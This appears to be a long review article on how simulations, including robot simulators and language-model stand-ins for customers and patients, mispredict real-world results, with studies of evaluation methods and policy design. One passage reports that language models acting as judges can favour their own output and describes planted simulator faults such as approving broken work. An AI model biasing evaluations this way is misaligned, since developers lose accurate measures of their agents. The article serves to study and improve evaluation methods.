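Equal bets would give the ordinary average. Under the betting rule, the bets shrink as the estimate approaches the simulators' prediction, so later trials do little to move it away. This improves the estimate if the prediction is good and worsens it if the prediction is bad. Chen and colleagues prove that the weighted average beats the ordinary one only if it reduces the variance by more than the square of any bias the bets introduce. They cannot measure either quantity directly, so they watch the gambler's winnings, which tend to grow only if the simulators help to predict the results.

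The test used a small robot arm that had to move a bucket 102 millimetres. Because the method assumes independent trials, the robot was switched off and left to cool for at least a minute between trials. Most of the simulator banks gave more accurate estimates of the placement error than the ordinary average, especially towards the end of the 30 trials, but a bank skewed towards low scores did not help. The evidence is thin, because the 90 sets of 30 trials were all drawn from the same 119 trials and overlapped heavily. The "simulators" were general-purpose probability distributions with no model of the arm, so the test provides little evidence about what a robot simulator adds.

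That method gives a single figure with no guarantee of its accuracy. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use bets to construct an interval instead. For every possible success rate, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that it is not the true rate. If the rate being tested is 90 per cent and the simulators keep predicting 60 per cent, the betting rule multiplies the gambler's money by 1.82 after each failure and by 0.91 after each success.

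If the true rate were 90 per cent, these bets would be fair, and a gambler who makes fair bets has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money. If the robot succeeds in 12 of its first 20 trials, the money grows about 38-fold, so the evaluator can rule out 90 per cent. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest rate that the evaluator has not ruled out, and contains the true rate with at least 95 per cent probability.

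Bad simulators can make the interval wide but cannot make it invalid, because only real results change the gambler's money. If the simulators had kept predicting 95 per cent, the gambler would have bet on success and lost almost everything, and 90 per cent would have stayed in the interval. Evaluators can also check the interval after every trial and stop when they like, but they still need independent trials from real conditions and a score with known upper and lower limits.

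In tests on artificial data and three kinds of robot, Chen and Weng's intervals were on average 52 per cent narrower than those of nine other methods, but only 32 per cent narrower with at most 30 trials and 10 per cent narrower with at most ten. These averages include older, more conservative methods, so the gain over the best competing method may be smaller.

### Certifying the gap in advance

Other researchers try to bound the gap before anyone tests the policy. The simulation lemma requires a figure for the model's error at each step, and *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) shows how to calculate one. For every state and action, the paper's *simulation-gap function* gives an upper bound on the difference between the next state in a simple mathematical model and the average next state in a detailed simulator.

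They sample states closely enough that every possible state is near a sampled one, then run both programs for one step from each sampled state, repeating the simulator's step 1,000 times to average out its randomness. They then fit a function that is at least as large as every difference they found between the programs, and add a margin for chance errors and unsampled states. This lets them design a controller that copes with any error within that limit.

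They tested this on a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller based on their earlier limit, which ignored the simulator's randomness, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs, while the new one had no collisions in 1,000. The formal guarantee is weaker than this result because it holds with a probability of about 96 per cent and covers the robot's average path, so an individual run could still hit an obstacle.

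The proof assumes that the simulator's randomness has a limited variance and that small changes in state have only small effects on the next state. The researchers estimated both limits from data. The second assumption may fail when objects touch, since a robot that clips a box can end up somewhere quite different from one that just misses it.

A more serious limitation is that both sides of the comparison are computer models. The certificate applies to a real robot only if the detailed simulator is close to reality, which the work assumes but does not test. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025), which also compares a mathematical model with a simulator, depends on the same condition. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measuring the gap with real data to future work. Repeating their procedure on hardware would require returning the robot to each sampled state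 a thousand times for every action.

### What the real trials have to include

The corrected estimate can account for the workers' habit of stepping in front of the robot, even though nobody modelled it, but only if they already do this during the paired runs. Suppose the designers do all 50 paired runs in the robot's first week, when the workers still keep to their usual routes. The designers might find a real success rate of 70 per cent, the same as in the simulator, and make no correction. Their interval would be narrow and centred on 70 per cent, but the true rate would drop to 60 per cent once the workers learned that the robot stops.

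The real trials therefore have to come from the situations in which people will use the policy, in the proportions in which those situations occur. Badithela and colleagues choose at random which situations to test on the real robot. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) also uses random selection, with the same kind of estimator, for fine manipulation. Luo and colleagues note that testers often prefer interesting or dangerous situations, which would bias the estimate unless the testers adjust for that preference. Trials around people are also hard to keep independent, because people remember earlier runs.

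Failures also have to be common enough to appear in the real trials. Suppose the robot injures someone once in 10,000 jobs and the simulator leaves out the cause. There is a 99.5 per cent chance that the 50 paired runs will include no injury. The real and simulated injury rates will then both be zero, and the variance formula will give an interval of zero width around zero. Chen and Weng's method avoids this false certainty, but after 50 trials without an injury, even the best possible bets could not rule out an injury rate of 5 per cent. The designers wanted a rate below one in a million, and showing that takes far more real trials than any of these studies ran.

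A correction measured for one policy may be badly wrong for another. Suppose the warehouse designers subtracted the two-metre rule's error of 35 deliveries an hour from the 80 simulated for the rule that steers around people. They would expect 45 and reject a policy that really makes 70. The correction can also change with the test conditions. Badithela and colleagues' simulator underestimated π0 by 0.5 points on average when they used all four starting positions, and by about 5 points when they left out the hardest one.

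Each new policy therefore needs fresh real trials, which also correct the simulation optimisation bias if the designers run them after choosing the policy. Data from earlier policies can still help. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict a policy's real score in each situation, using simulated runs or tests of earlier policies as well as some real trials. Real trials of the current policy then correct the network's average error, so they don't each need a matching simulated run. To estimate how often a robot arm could stack two blocks, the paper combines 100 real runs with 5,000 simulated runs of a different policy and 200 photographs of blocks waiting to be stacked. In a driving test that used a more detailed simulation in place of reality, records from five earlier policies helped reduce the variance of the estimate for a sixth by 38 per cent. A team that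 retrains its policy every week could use such records to run fewer new real trials, but it would still need some every week.

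## Simulated people as stand-ins for real ones

When the policy under test is an AI agent that talks to customers, every real trial requires a person to talk to it. A company that changes its agent every week can hardly recruit hundreds of people each time, so developers often use a second AI program, called a *user simulator*, to play the customer. The simulator is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with written instructions about what the customer wants.

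A user simulator is far more flexible than the warehouse's simulated workers because it can reply to anything the agent writes. It has also learned from a vast amount of human writing, so it may react in ways its developers never thought of. But few real customers may react the way a fluent simulator does. Researchers have checked how closely the two match with paired tests, in which people and simulators bring the same tasks to the same agent.

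### How τ-bench works

Many developers test customer-service agents on *τ-bench*, which the company Sierra released in 2024. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. In each task, a simulated customer receives a goal, often with conditions. One customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat.

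The agent does not see these instructions and has to find out what the customer wants. It has the company's policy and tools for looking up and changing records in a database. For example, the airline's policy forbids changes to the cheapest tickets, so the agent must sometimes refuse, even if the customer insists.

When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one the correct actions would have produced. If the agent also had to tell the customer something, such as the size of a refund, the program searches the agent's messages for it. The agent passes the task only if every check succeeds.

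This check is automatic, but the people who wrote its answers made mistakes. Princeton's public results page *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns of known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and contradictory policies. Sierra has since revised the tasks using corrections from the benchmark's users. The faults make any single success rate on the original version doubtful, but they matter less when researchers compare people with simulators on the same tasks.

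### Paid customers and simulated ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on all 165 tasks. They recruited 451 people in the United States through Prolific, a service that supplies paid participants, and had three of them attempt each task. They also ran 31 user simulators on the same tasks. The people and the simulators all used the same agent, which ran on the model GPT-5.2.

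The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 per cent with the most favourable one. A company that relied on that simulator would have overstated the agent's success rate with people by about 14 points, whereas chance would move the figure for people by only about four points either way.

Judging from the transcripts, simulated customers were easier to serve partly because they gave more details at the start, while people often typed fragments and waited for the next question. One person returning an air purifier gave only a name and postcode, then could not say which order it came from. The same return took the person eight turns and the simulator three. People also complained more sharply when something went wrong, whereas simulators tended to suggest politely that the agent try something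 else.

Zhou and colleagues turned such differences into an index of likeness. For each habit they counted, such as how many of the customer's messages contained a polite phrase, they compared the simulator's figure M with the people's figure H:

likeness = 100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 per cent of its messages and people were polite in 15.3 per cent of theirs, which gives a similarity score of about 48. The index averages six scores. Four cover the customers' style, the information they gave, their requests for clarification and their reactions to problems. The fifth compares the agent's success when working with simulators and with people on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares the ratings that simulators and people gave the agent. The best simulator, which used DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index. When the researchers compared one group of people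 with another, the score was 92.7.

A simulator with a high score on this index may still predict the agent's success poorly. A simulator based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3, mainly because its conversations were unlike those of real customers. Yet on tasks of similar difficulty, the agent's success rates with this simulator differed from those with people by about eight points on average, roughly the same as the difference between two groups of people. For GPT-5.1, which scored 73.5 on the index, the difference was 17 points. A developer who only needs a success rate might therefore be better off with the less lifelike simulator, though that would need to be checked on new tasks.

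Simulators are also used to rate the agent, and here their ratings were mostly too favorable. When GPT-5.1 and the participants rated the same conversations on whether the agent seemed human (no, partially or yes), GPT-5.1's average was higher by more than half the width of the scale. GPT-5.1 also gave much higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the agent had completed the task.

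People also disagreed with the automatic check, judging the agent successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the check had marked as failures. Some of these customers may have been wrong, since they could not see the database and would not know if a refund had gone to the wrong card. But the check also passes an agent that correctly refuses a request, and a customer may leave such a conversation with nothing. The 63.6 per cent therefore measures correct database changes and messages, and is weak evidence of how many customers were satisfied.

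One possible remedy is to tell the simulator to behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, asking it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the 11 per cent for real people. But its expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from people's 6 per cent, and it showed less emotion. Its overall score for likeness to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was a small experiment with one prompt, and a different prompt might work better.

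The human data in the comparison also has a weakness, because the participants were paid to play customers. Someone who has really lost a holiday booking may be angrier, or more careful to have the booking number ready. The researchers also used a language model to remove conversations in which participants had played their part badly, which may have removed some of the confusion that real customers bring. The tests show that simulators differ from people playing customers, but how far either differs from real customers is still unknown.

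### Which customers the simulator resembles

In a related study published in January 2026, *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues first used GPT-4o as the agent throughout and changed only the model that played the customer on the 115 shop tasks. The agent's success rate was 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that upgraded its simulator between two tests could easily mistake this gap of about nine points for an improvement in its agent.

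The researchers then asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to attempt 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those the agent never completed in five simulated runs to those it always completed. The agent's average simulated success rate on them was therefore 50 per cent.

The success rate with American participants was 45.2 per cent, fairly close to the simulated rate, but this average combined two groups with different results. The rate was 50.6 per cent among white speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated figure, and 39.4 per cent among Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among the Black speakers aged 55 and over it was only 33.4 per cent, though there were just 22 of them. The difference between the two dialect groups remained after the researchers allowed for age, education,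 experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. The success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria did not differ significantly from one another or from those of Americans of the same age.

To measure how well simulation predicted the results at each level of difficulty, Seshadri and colleagues calculated a *calibration error*:

error = Σ w_i |R_i − S_i|

Here S_i is the agent's success rate with simulated customers on tasks of difficulty i, R_i is its success rate with people, and w_i is the share of human conversations at that difficulty. The error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

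These errors are probably somewhat overstated, because five runs are too few to measure a task's difficulty accurately. An agent that succeeds on a task 20 per cent of the time will fail all five runs about one time in three. Some tasks in the "never completed" group are therefore easier than they look, and people would get better results on them even if the simulator were perfect. But this cannot explain the difference between the two dialect groups, because the researchers compared both with the same simulated results.

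Changing the simulator's instructions helped some groups and hurt others. When the researchers told it to be less polite, the calibration error fell for Indian and Kenyan participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but rose for Nigerians and for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it an Indian name and a home in Mumbai made it a better stand-in for Indian participants, but the same trick with Kenyan names and Nairobi made it a worse one for Kenyans. A company would need real conversations with each group to know whether a change had helped. (The participants all received the same pay, which is worth more in some countries than in others and may have affected how hard they tried.)

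Simulators can also mislead developers about what to fix. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones, and decided who was responsible for each failure. They blamed the agent alone for 49 per cent of the failures with simulated customers but about 24 per cent of those with real ones. Real customers were usually responsible for the failures in their conversations, for instance because they misunderstood the task or completed only part of it. A team that saw only the failures with simulated customers might spend its time correcting the agent's mistakes when it should be teaching the agent to handle customers' mistakes.

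### Patients who consult a chatbot

Misunderstandings are more dangerous when people need medical advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run at the University of Oxford with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

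The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, most often a search engine or a trusted website. The participants had to choose a response and name the conditions they had considered. Each group produced 600 answers.

Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models and later repeated the three chatbot arms with a language model in the role of the patient.

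| Who answered | Named a relevant condition (%) | Chose the right response (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9 | 56.3 |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7 | 57.3 |
| People using the models | under 34.5 | under 44.2 |

People with a chatbot chose the right response about as often as the group without one, and they were less likely to name a relevant condition. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important symptoms. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of all conversations or slightly more, but many people left it out of their answers. Choosing was not easy, since the chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only a third of these were correct.

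The simulated patients revealed part of the problem. Compared with the models alone, their scores for naming conditions dropped more than half as much as real people's did, but their scores for choosing a response did not drop. The simulated patients also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. If the prediction had been perfect, people would have scored ten points higher on a scenario where simulated patients scored ten points higher. For choosing a response, people scored only two to three points higher, depending on the chatbot, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. Each estimate rests on ten scenarios and is very uncertain, but none gives a developer much reason to trust the simulation.

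The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right response or all ten chose a wrong one. Real patients varied much more, and small differences could matter a great deal. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. An evaluator making a safety claim has to find failures like this, and simulated patients who all describe their symptoms in similar ways are unlikely to produce many.

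The trial is limited because its participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness and its chatbots, tested in 2024, are now old. Newer models may ask better questions, although Bean and colleagues warn that higher scores for a model alone might only widen the gap. The comparison with the group that had no chatbot is more reliable, because that group also imagined symptoms for the same pay. The simulation had no such group, so even if it had reproduced the three chatbot arms accurately, it could not have shown whether people would do better without a chatbot.

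### Why simulated patients are so alike

*The Average Patient* (2026) offers an explanation for this uniformity. It compares 17 language models with real people who filled in mental health questionnaires. In the main comparison, the models received one line stating how severe the simulated patient's condition was. Two real people with the same total score on a depression questionnaire often have different symptoms, such as poor sleep in one and trouble concentrating in the other. The simulated patients tended to report nearly every symptom at a middling level. Across the questionnaires, their answers were 1.5 to 11 times less varied than those of real people with the same total.

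The study gives a limit on how much simulated patients can vary. It measures variety as *entropy*, written H, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed on average to identify an outcome. If Π is the description given to the model and X_k its answer to question k, then

H(all answers) ≤ H(Π) + Σ_k H(X_k | Π)

The last term is the randomness left in each answer once the description is fixed. A description that names one of four severities supplies at most two bits of information, enough to tell four kinds of patient apart. If the model then gives nearly the same answer to each question every time, a thousand runs of the simulator produce near-copies of a few patients.

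This matters for an agent that interviews patients because it has to notice which symptoms are absent, and it can't be tested on that if every simulated patient has every symptom. The remedy that worked best was to give the model a real person's list of symptoms and ask it only to put them into words, which restored between half and two-thirds of the missing variation. This resembles the engineers' practice of feeding recorded inputs into a simulator, and it too requires records, in this case from real people.

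The study also provides some support for using paid actors as a benchmark. It drew on an experiment in which 39 healthy students pretended to have been injured to get a tuition discount. They answered "not at all" to questions about symptoms 0.90 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same total score. For language models playing injured students, the ratio was at most 0.37. People who pretend may therefore resemble the people they imitate much more closely than language models do, at least on a questionnaire.

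### How to check a simulator

If lifelike conversation is not enough, developers need to know which checks on a simulator to trust. In November 2026, a different team, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, tested existing checks in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They started from records of real people working with AI agents on websites, games and other projects. A simulator took the part of each person and worked through the project again with a new agent. The researchers then planted ten faults in the simulator, one at a time, and looked at whether each fault lowered its score on the checks.

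Some of the faults were crude, such as pursuing a different goal or switching language. Others were easier to miss, such as approving broken work or suggesting technical fixes that the real person could not have known. Two of three existing sets of checks detected six of the ten faults, and the third detected five. The behavioural part of the index from Zhou, Sun and colleagues detected none. However, it was designed to compare whole populations of customers, and half of these faults concern individual users. One set of checks, VISTA, almost always ranked simulators higher when they had been told to approve broken work.

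None of the four detected favouritism, which the researchers introduced by telling the simulator to excuse one agent's mistakes and give it warmer feedback. Each conversation could still look natural, since some real users are generous, but the favoured agent rose in the rankings. Favouritism could also arise unintentionally, because language models that act as judges sometimes prefer their own output. This is a particular concern for a company that uses the same model as both customer and agent.

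Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose checking a simulator at three levels: whether it ranks agents as real users do, whether simulated users as a group behave like real ones, and whether each simulated user keeps to the goals and character of the person it represents. Their checks detected all ten faults in their test. However, they had chosen the faults themselves and designed the checks to fill the gaps they had found, so another team should repeat the test with faults it has chosen. When favouritism affected only a tenth of the conversations, the ranking check could barely tell the affected sets from the unaffected ones.

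The ranking check compares the simulator's ranking of agents with a ranking by real users. Real users can rank agents already in use, but a simulator might rank a new agent above them that no real user has tried. The developers would then have to collect human judgements of the new agent to find out whether the simulator's ranking was right.

### The case for simulators in comparing agents

Most of these findings concern claims about how well a system performs in absolute terms, but developers often need only to rank versions, for example to see whether this week's is better than last week's. A simulator that is too polite to both may still rank them correctly. It can also repeat every task after each change, at any hour, with no memory of the last conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues defend simulators as a fast and repeatable way to compare many models.

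*Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025) offers some evidence for this view. It tested models on directing patients to the right hospital department, and found largely the same pattern of results when a different language model simulated the patient. The results therefore did not depend on a single simulator, but the two language models may share the same faults. The study also ran a check with people, but it used only three doctors playing patients, who presumably described symptoms better than most patients would.

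Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested this more directly, with nine agents and six simulators. The simulator that ranked the agents best had a rank correlation of 0.67 with real users. If there were no ties, it put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. Their own best simulator overall was more lifelike but got only 26 pairs right. Both did much better than guessing, though a developer choosing between two similar agents would want to know which pairs were wrong. A language model judged whether the real users were satisfied, so the true agreement could be higher or lower.

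A simulator is most likely to misrank agents when they differ in a skill it does not test. Suppose one agent asks careful questions and another acts at once on whatever the customer has written. If the simulated customer supplies every detail in the first message, the careful agent's questions don't help and may even make it look slow. With real customers who forget their order numbers, the careful agent could easily be better. Training an agent against the simulator makes this worse, because the training doesn't reward asking questions.

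Sierra acknowledges that simulated users are often unreliable. Its later benchmark, *τ²-bench*, restricts them to a set of tools and to facts they can observe. This should prevent some invented answers, but it does not make the simulated customers forgetful or impatient. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area and reporting whether the agents rank in the same order. This costs much less than using people throughout, and it would expose the error in the example above if the smaller set included customers who leave things out.

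### Moderation rules in simulated communities

Some researchers simulate online communities, with a language model writing each member's posts, to help platforms choose their rules. A platform might, for example, be deciding whether to add a bot that replies calmly to the first rude message in a discussion. *From Plausible to Causal* (Goyal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that believable simulated discussions are not enough to decide this, because the platform needs to know what the bot would cause. "Cause" can mean two things here.

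They give an invented example with 1,000 simulated discussions, each run with and without the bot. Without it, 30 per cent turn into severe harassment, and with it, 8 per cent do. If the bot never makes a discussion worse, it prevents harassment in 220 of the 1,000. A moderator might ask how many of the 300 discussions that went wrong without the bot would have stayed civil with it. The answer is 220 out of 300, or 73 per cent, which is the *probability of necessity*: the absence of the bot was necessary for the harassment in those cases. A designer might instead ask how many of the 920 discussions that stayed civil with the bot would have gone wrong without it. That is 220 out of 920, or 24 per cent, the *probability of sufficiency*. In general, if p₁ is the rate of harassment without the bot and p₀ the rate with it,

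necessity = 1 − p₀/p₁  sufficiency = 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)

The same bot therefore looks very important to someone investigating harassment and much less important to someone explaining why most discussions are civil. The assumption that the bot never does harm may well be false, since some people find a calm reply patronising. Goyal and colleagues note that if it is false, the formulas give only lower limits.

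On a live platform, moderators tend to step in where trouble has already started, so moderated discussions may look worse than unmoderated ones. A simulator avoids this problem because researchers decide which discussions get the bot and can run each one with and without it. But the result is a causal claim about the simulator. Goyal and colleagues call it *simulator-conditional* and want researchers to state it that way, for example by writing that the probability of necessity is 73 per cent in simulation.

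They consider a simulator adequate if its two rates, p₁ and p₀, are close to the real ones for the rule and the outcome in question. Errors that preserve the ratio of the rates matter less, because the probability of necessity depends only on that ratio. If the real rates were 15 and 4 per cent, half the simulated ones, the probability of necessity would still be 73 per cent, though the probability of sufficiency would fall from 24 to about 11 per cent. If the real rates were 10 and 8 per cent, the probability of necessity would be only 20 per cent, and the simulator would have badly misled both the moderator and the designer.

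A platform can estimate the rate without the bot from its own records, but it has no data on the rate with the bot until it tries one, and members may respond differently once they know the bot is there. Goyal and colleagues therefore suggest testing simulators on moderation measures whose real effects researchers have already studied, such as bans, restrictions on whole communities, explanations for removed posts and reminders of the rules. Knowing whether a simulator ranks these effects correctly would be useful even if it gets their sizes wrong.

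Researchers have published the effects of some well-known bans, and a language model's training data may include them. A simulator that reproduces those effects in such a test might therefore be repeating published results, and could still fail on a rule that nobody has tried. Recent measures whose results are not yet public would make a fairer test. The most direct evidence about the bot itself would come from adding it to a random sample of real discussions and comparing both rates with the simulated ones.

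## Rules designed in simulation and then tried for real

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two computer tournaments to find a good rule for dealing with someone whose interests partly conflict with one's own. Every player was a program, but Axelrod used the results to advise people.

### Axelrod's tournaments

The programs played the *prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player more in that round whatever the other does, yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did earlier, so cooperating may earn more points overall.

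Game theorists sent in 14 programs for the first tournament, and Axelrod added one that chose at random. Each program played 200-round matches against all the others and against a copy of itself. The simplest entry, *tit for tat*, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It averaged 504.5 points a match, and the runner-up averaged 500.4. Two players who always cooperate would each score 600. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries. He received 62, from six countries, and tit for tat won again, even though the other entrants had time to prepare for it.

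Tit for tat never outscores its opponent, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It won by doing fairly well with almost everyone. Axelrod advised people not to envy the other side's success, not to defect first, to return both cooperation and defection, and not to be too clever.

Axelrod knew that no rule is best against every opponent. A more patient rule than tit for tat, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, and it came 24th because some of the new programs exploited its delay in retaliating. Axelrod also recalculated the second tournament with six different mixtures of opponents. Tit for tat won five times and came second once, so its success did not depend on one particular mixture, though all six came from the same set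 of entries.

Later entrants did change the result. In a 2004 competition, a team from the University of Southampton entered 60 programs that could recognise one another by their opening moves. When two of them met, one let the other exploit it. The team took the top three places, while many of its other programs finished near the bottom. In 2017, Harper, Knight and colleagues used machine learning to train programs against more than 170 opponents, and the trained programs won tournaments against all of them. The training had tuned the programs to those opponents, so their wins are weak evidence of how they would do against others.

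Axelrod's programs also made every move they intended, whereas people make mistakes. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The other copies the defection in the next round, while the first copies the other's earlier cooperation. They then take turns to defect until another mistake either restores cooperation or leaves them both defecting. If both players are equally likely to make mistakes, all four combinations of moves are equally common in the long run, and each player averages

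(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25

points a round instead of 3. Two players who tossed coins would do as well. Making mistakes rarer delays the fall but does not change the long-run average. If each player gets one move in a hundred wrong, the average over a 200-round match is about 2.46. A version that forgives about a third of defections soon returns to cooperation, so its average stays close to 3 when mistakes are rare.

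Whether Axelrod's advice suits people also depends on what other people do. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette (2019) asked participants in an experiment to choose complete strategies for the repeated game. Most chose to always defect, to play tit for tat, or to cooperate until the other player defected and then never again. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber (2012) had a computer reverse some of the players' moves at random. In the games where cooperation could be profitable, the successful strategies did not retaliate against a first defection. Axelrod's winner therefore resembles a rule many people use, but his advice to return every defection is too strict where mistakes are common.

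### When people respond to the rule

The programs in a tournament keep the same rules throughout, but people can change theirs. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas used this point to criticize the common practice of fitting a model to past data and using it to predict what a new government policy would do. His argument is known as the *Lucas critique*. The data came from people who were responding to the old policy, and if the new one gives them reason to behave differently, the relationships in the model may no longer hold.

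One of Lucas's examples was inflation. Unemployment had often been low when prices rose quickly, so a government might accept more inflation in the hope of creating jobs. This could work while the price rises surprised people. Once workers and firms expected the rises, they would allow for them when setting wages, and unemployment would return to its old level while the higher inflation remained. The warehouse designers made a similar mistake when they relied on how workers had walked before the robot arrived.

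Even if Lucas's critique is right, some past regularities can survive a change of policy, because people may not notice the change or may gain nothing by responding to it. Lucas proposed modelling what people want and what they are able to do, which a policy is less likely to change, and working out from this how they would behave under each policy. But a modeller may misjudge what people want, or how skilfully they pursue it. Another approach is to observe how people respond to several rules and fit simulated people to those responses. Researchers have used both approaches to design rules, and have tested those rules on human players.

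### Taxes learned from simulated workers

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) takes an approach close to Lucas's remedy. Its simulated economy has four workers who gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. More skilled workers earn more for each house. Each worker is a program that learns by trial and error to get the most benefit from its income after allowing for the effort of earning it. Another program sets tax rates for seven income brackets and shares the revenue equally among the workers. It learns to maximise total income multiplied by equality, where equality is one minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality.

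The workers and the taxes adapt to each other during training. Some workers learned to alternate between high and low incomes between tax periods because this reduced their total tax. Even so, the learned taxes scored 16 per cent higher than the best alternative, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that sets rates according to how strongly earnings respond to tax. Compared with no taxes, the learned taxes raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered total income by 11 per cent. In a later paper with the same main title, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) found that in very simple economies their method arrives at the best tax according to economic theory. This is good evidence that the method works, but it does not show that people respond to taxes as the simulated workers do.

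For the 2020 paper, the researchers also recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Groups of four played five-minute games for real money under four tax systems: no taxes, US federal rates, Saez's formula and a learned schedule. On equality multiplied by total income, the learned schedule did about as well as Saez's formula and significantly better than no taxes. On a measure that gives more weight to poorer players' welfare, it did significantly better than all three alternatives.

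The experiment did not test the 16 per cent advantage, which came from simulated taxes that changed from one period to the next. The people played under a single fixed schedule. That schedule performed about as well as Saez's formula with both simulated workers and people, so the two results roughly agreed on this measure.

Zheng and colleagues also changed the game for the human players. They removed trading because they could not design a usable trading screen, although trade had helped the learned taxes spread income in the simulation. They also made gathering effortless, raised the effort of building by half, and cut the income thresholds to a third because people earned less than the simulated workers. Some players blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. A difference between the human and simulated scores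 could therefore have had several causes.

The researchers left out 14 of the 125 human games because the players' total income was below 1,000 coins. They wanted to remove games spoiled by bad connections or by players who did not move. But total income is part of the score, so the cutoff may also have removed games in which a tax discouraged people from working. The experiment gives some support to a ranking of taxes within this small game, and the researchers do not endorse the tax schedule for a real economy.

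### Sharing rules fitted to human players

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues instead fitted their simulated players to human behaviour. In their game, each of four players receives some coins every round and decides how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a sharing rule divides it among the players. If the shares are equal, a player gets back only 0.4 of a coin for each coin contributed, so each player is tempted to let the others contribute. In some games, one player received ten coins a round and the others as few as two.

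The researchers recorded people playing and trained neural networks to contribute and vote as those people did. They used these simulated players to find a sharing rule that would win votes, tried it with new groups of people, then repeated the process with the new data added. In the final tests, people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play again.

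| Rival to the learned rule | Votes for the learned rule (%) |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66 |
| Shares in proportion to coins contributed | 61 |
| Shares in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 55 |
| Rule learned from self-interested simulated players | 57 |
| Decisions by trained human referees | 63 |

Before these votes, tests with simulated players had correctly predicted that the strongest of the three simple rivals would be the one based on the fraction contributed. Against that rival, the learned rule won overall but had no reliable advantage when starting incomes were most unequal. The learned rule also rewards players for contributing a large fraction of what they have, but it returns almost nothing to those who contribute less than about half. The human referees had only about an hour's training, so they were a fairly weak comparison.

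The vote against the rule learned from self-interested players bears directly on Lucas's remedy. Koster and colleagues trained that rule in the same way, except that the simulated players tried only to maximise their own returns. When players started with unequal incomes, the rule paid mainly the three poorer ones. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less. When all four started with equal incomes, people showed no clear preference between the two rules. The assumption of self-interest was therefore good enough when incomes were equal but misleading when they were unequal.

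In a follow-up, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tested simulated players in a game where early choices affect later rounds. Four players share a pool that starts at 200 units. Each round, a rule allocates some or all of the pool to the players, who decide how much to return and keep the rest. The amount they return grows by 40 per cent, but the pool cannot exceed 200 units, and it runs out if they keep too much.

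Simple rules worked badly with people. When everyone received an equal share, only 5 per cent of games lasted 40 rounds with all four players still active. When each player's share was proportional to what they had last returned, anyone who returned nothing got nothing from then on. Under that rule, 60 per cent of games lasted 40 rounds, but none of those games still had all four players active by then.

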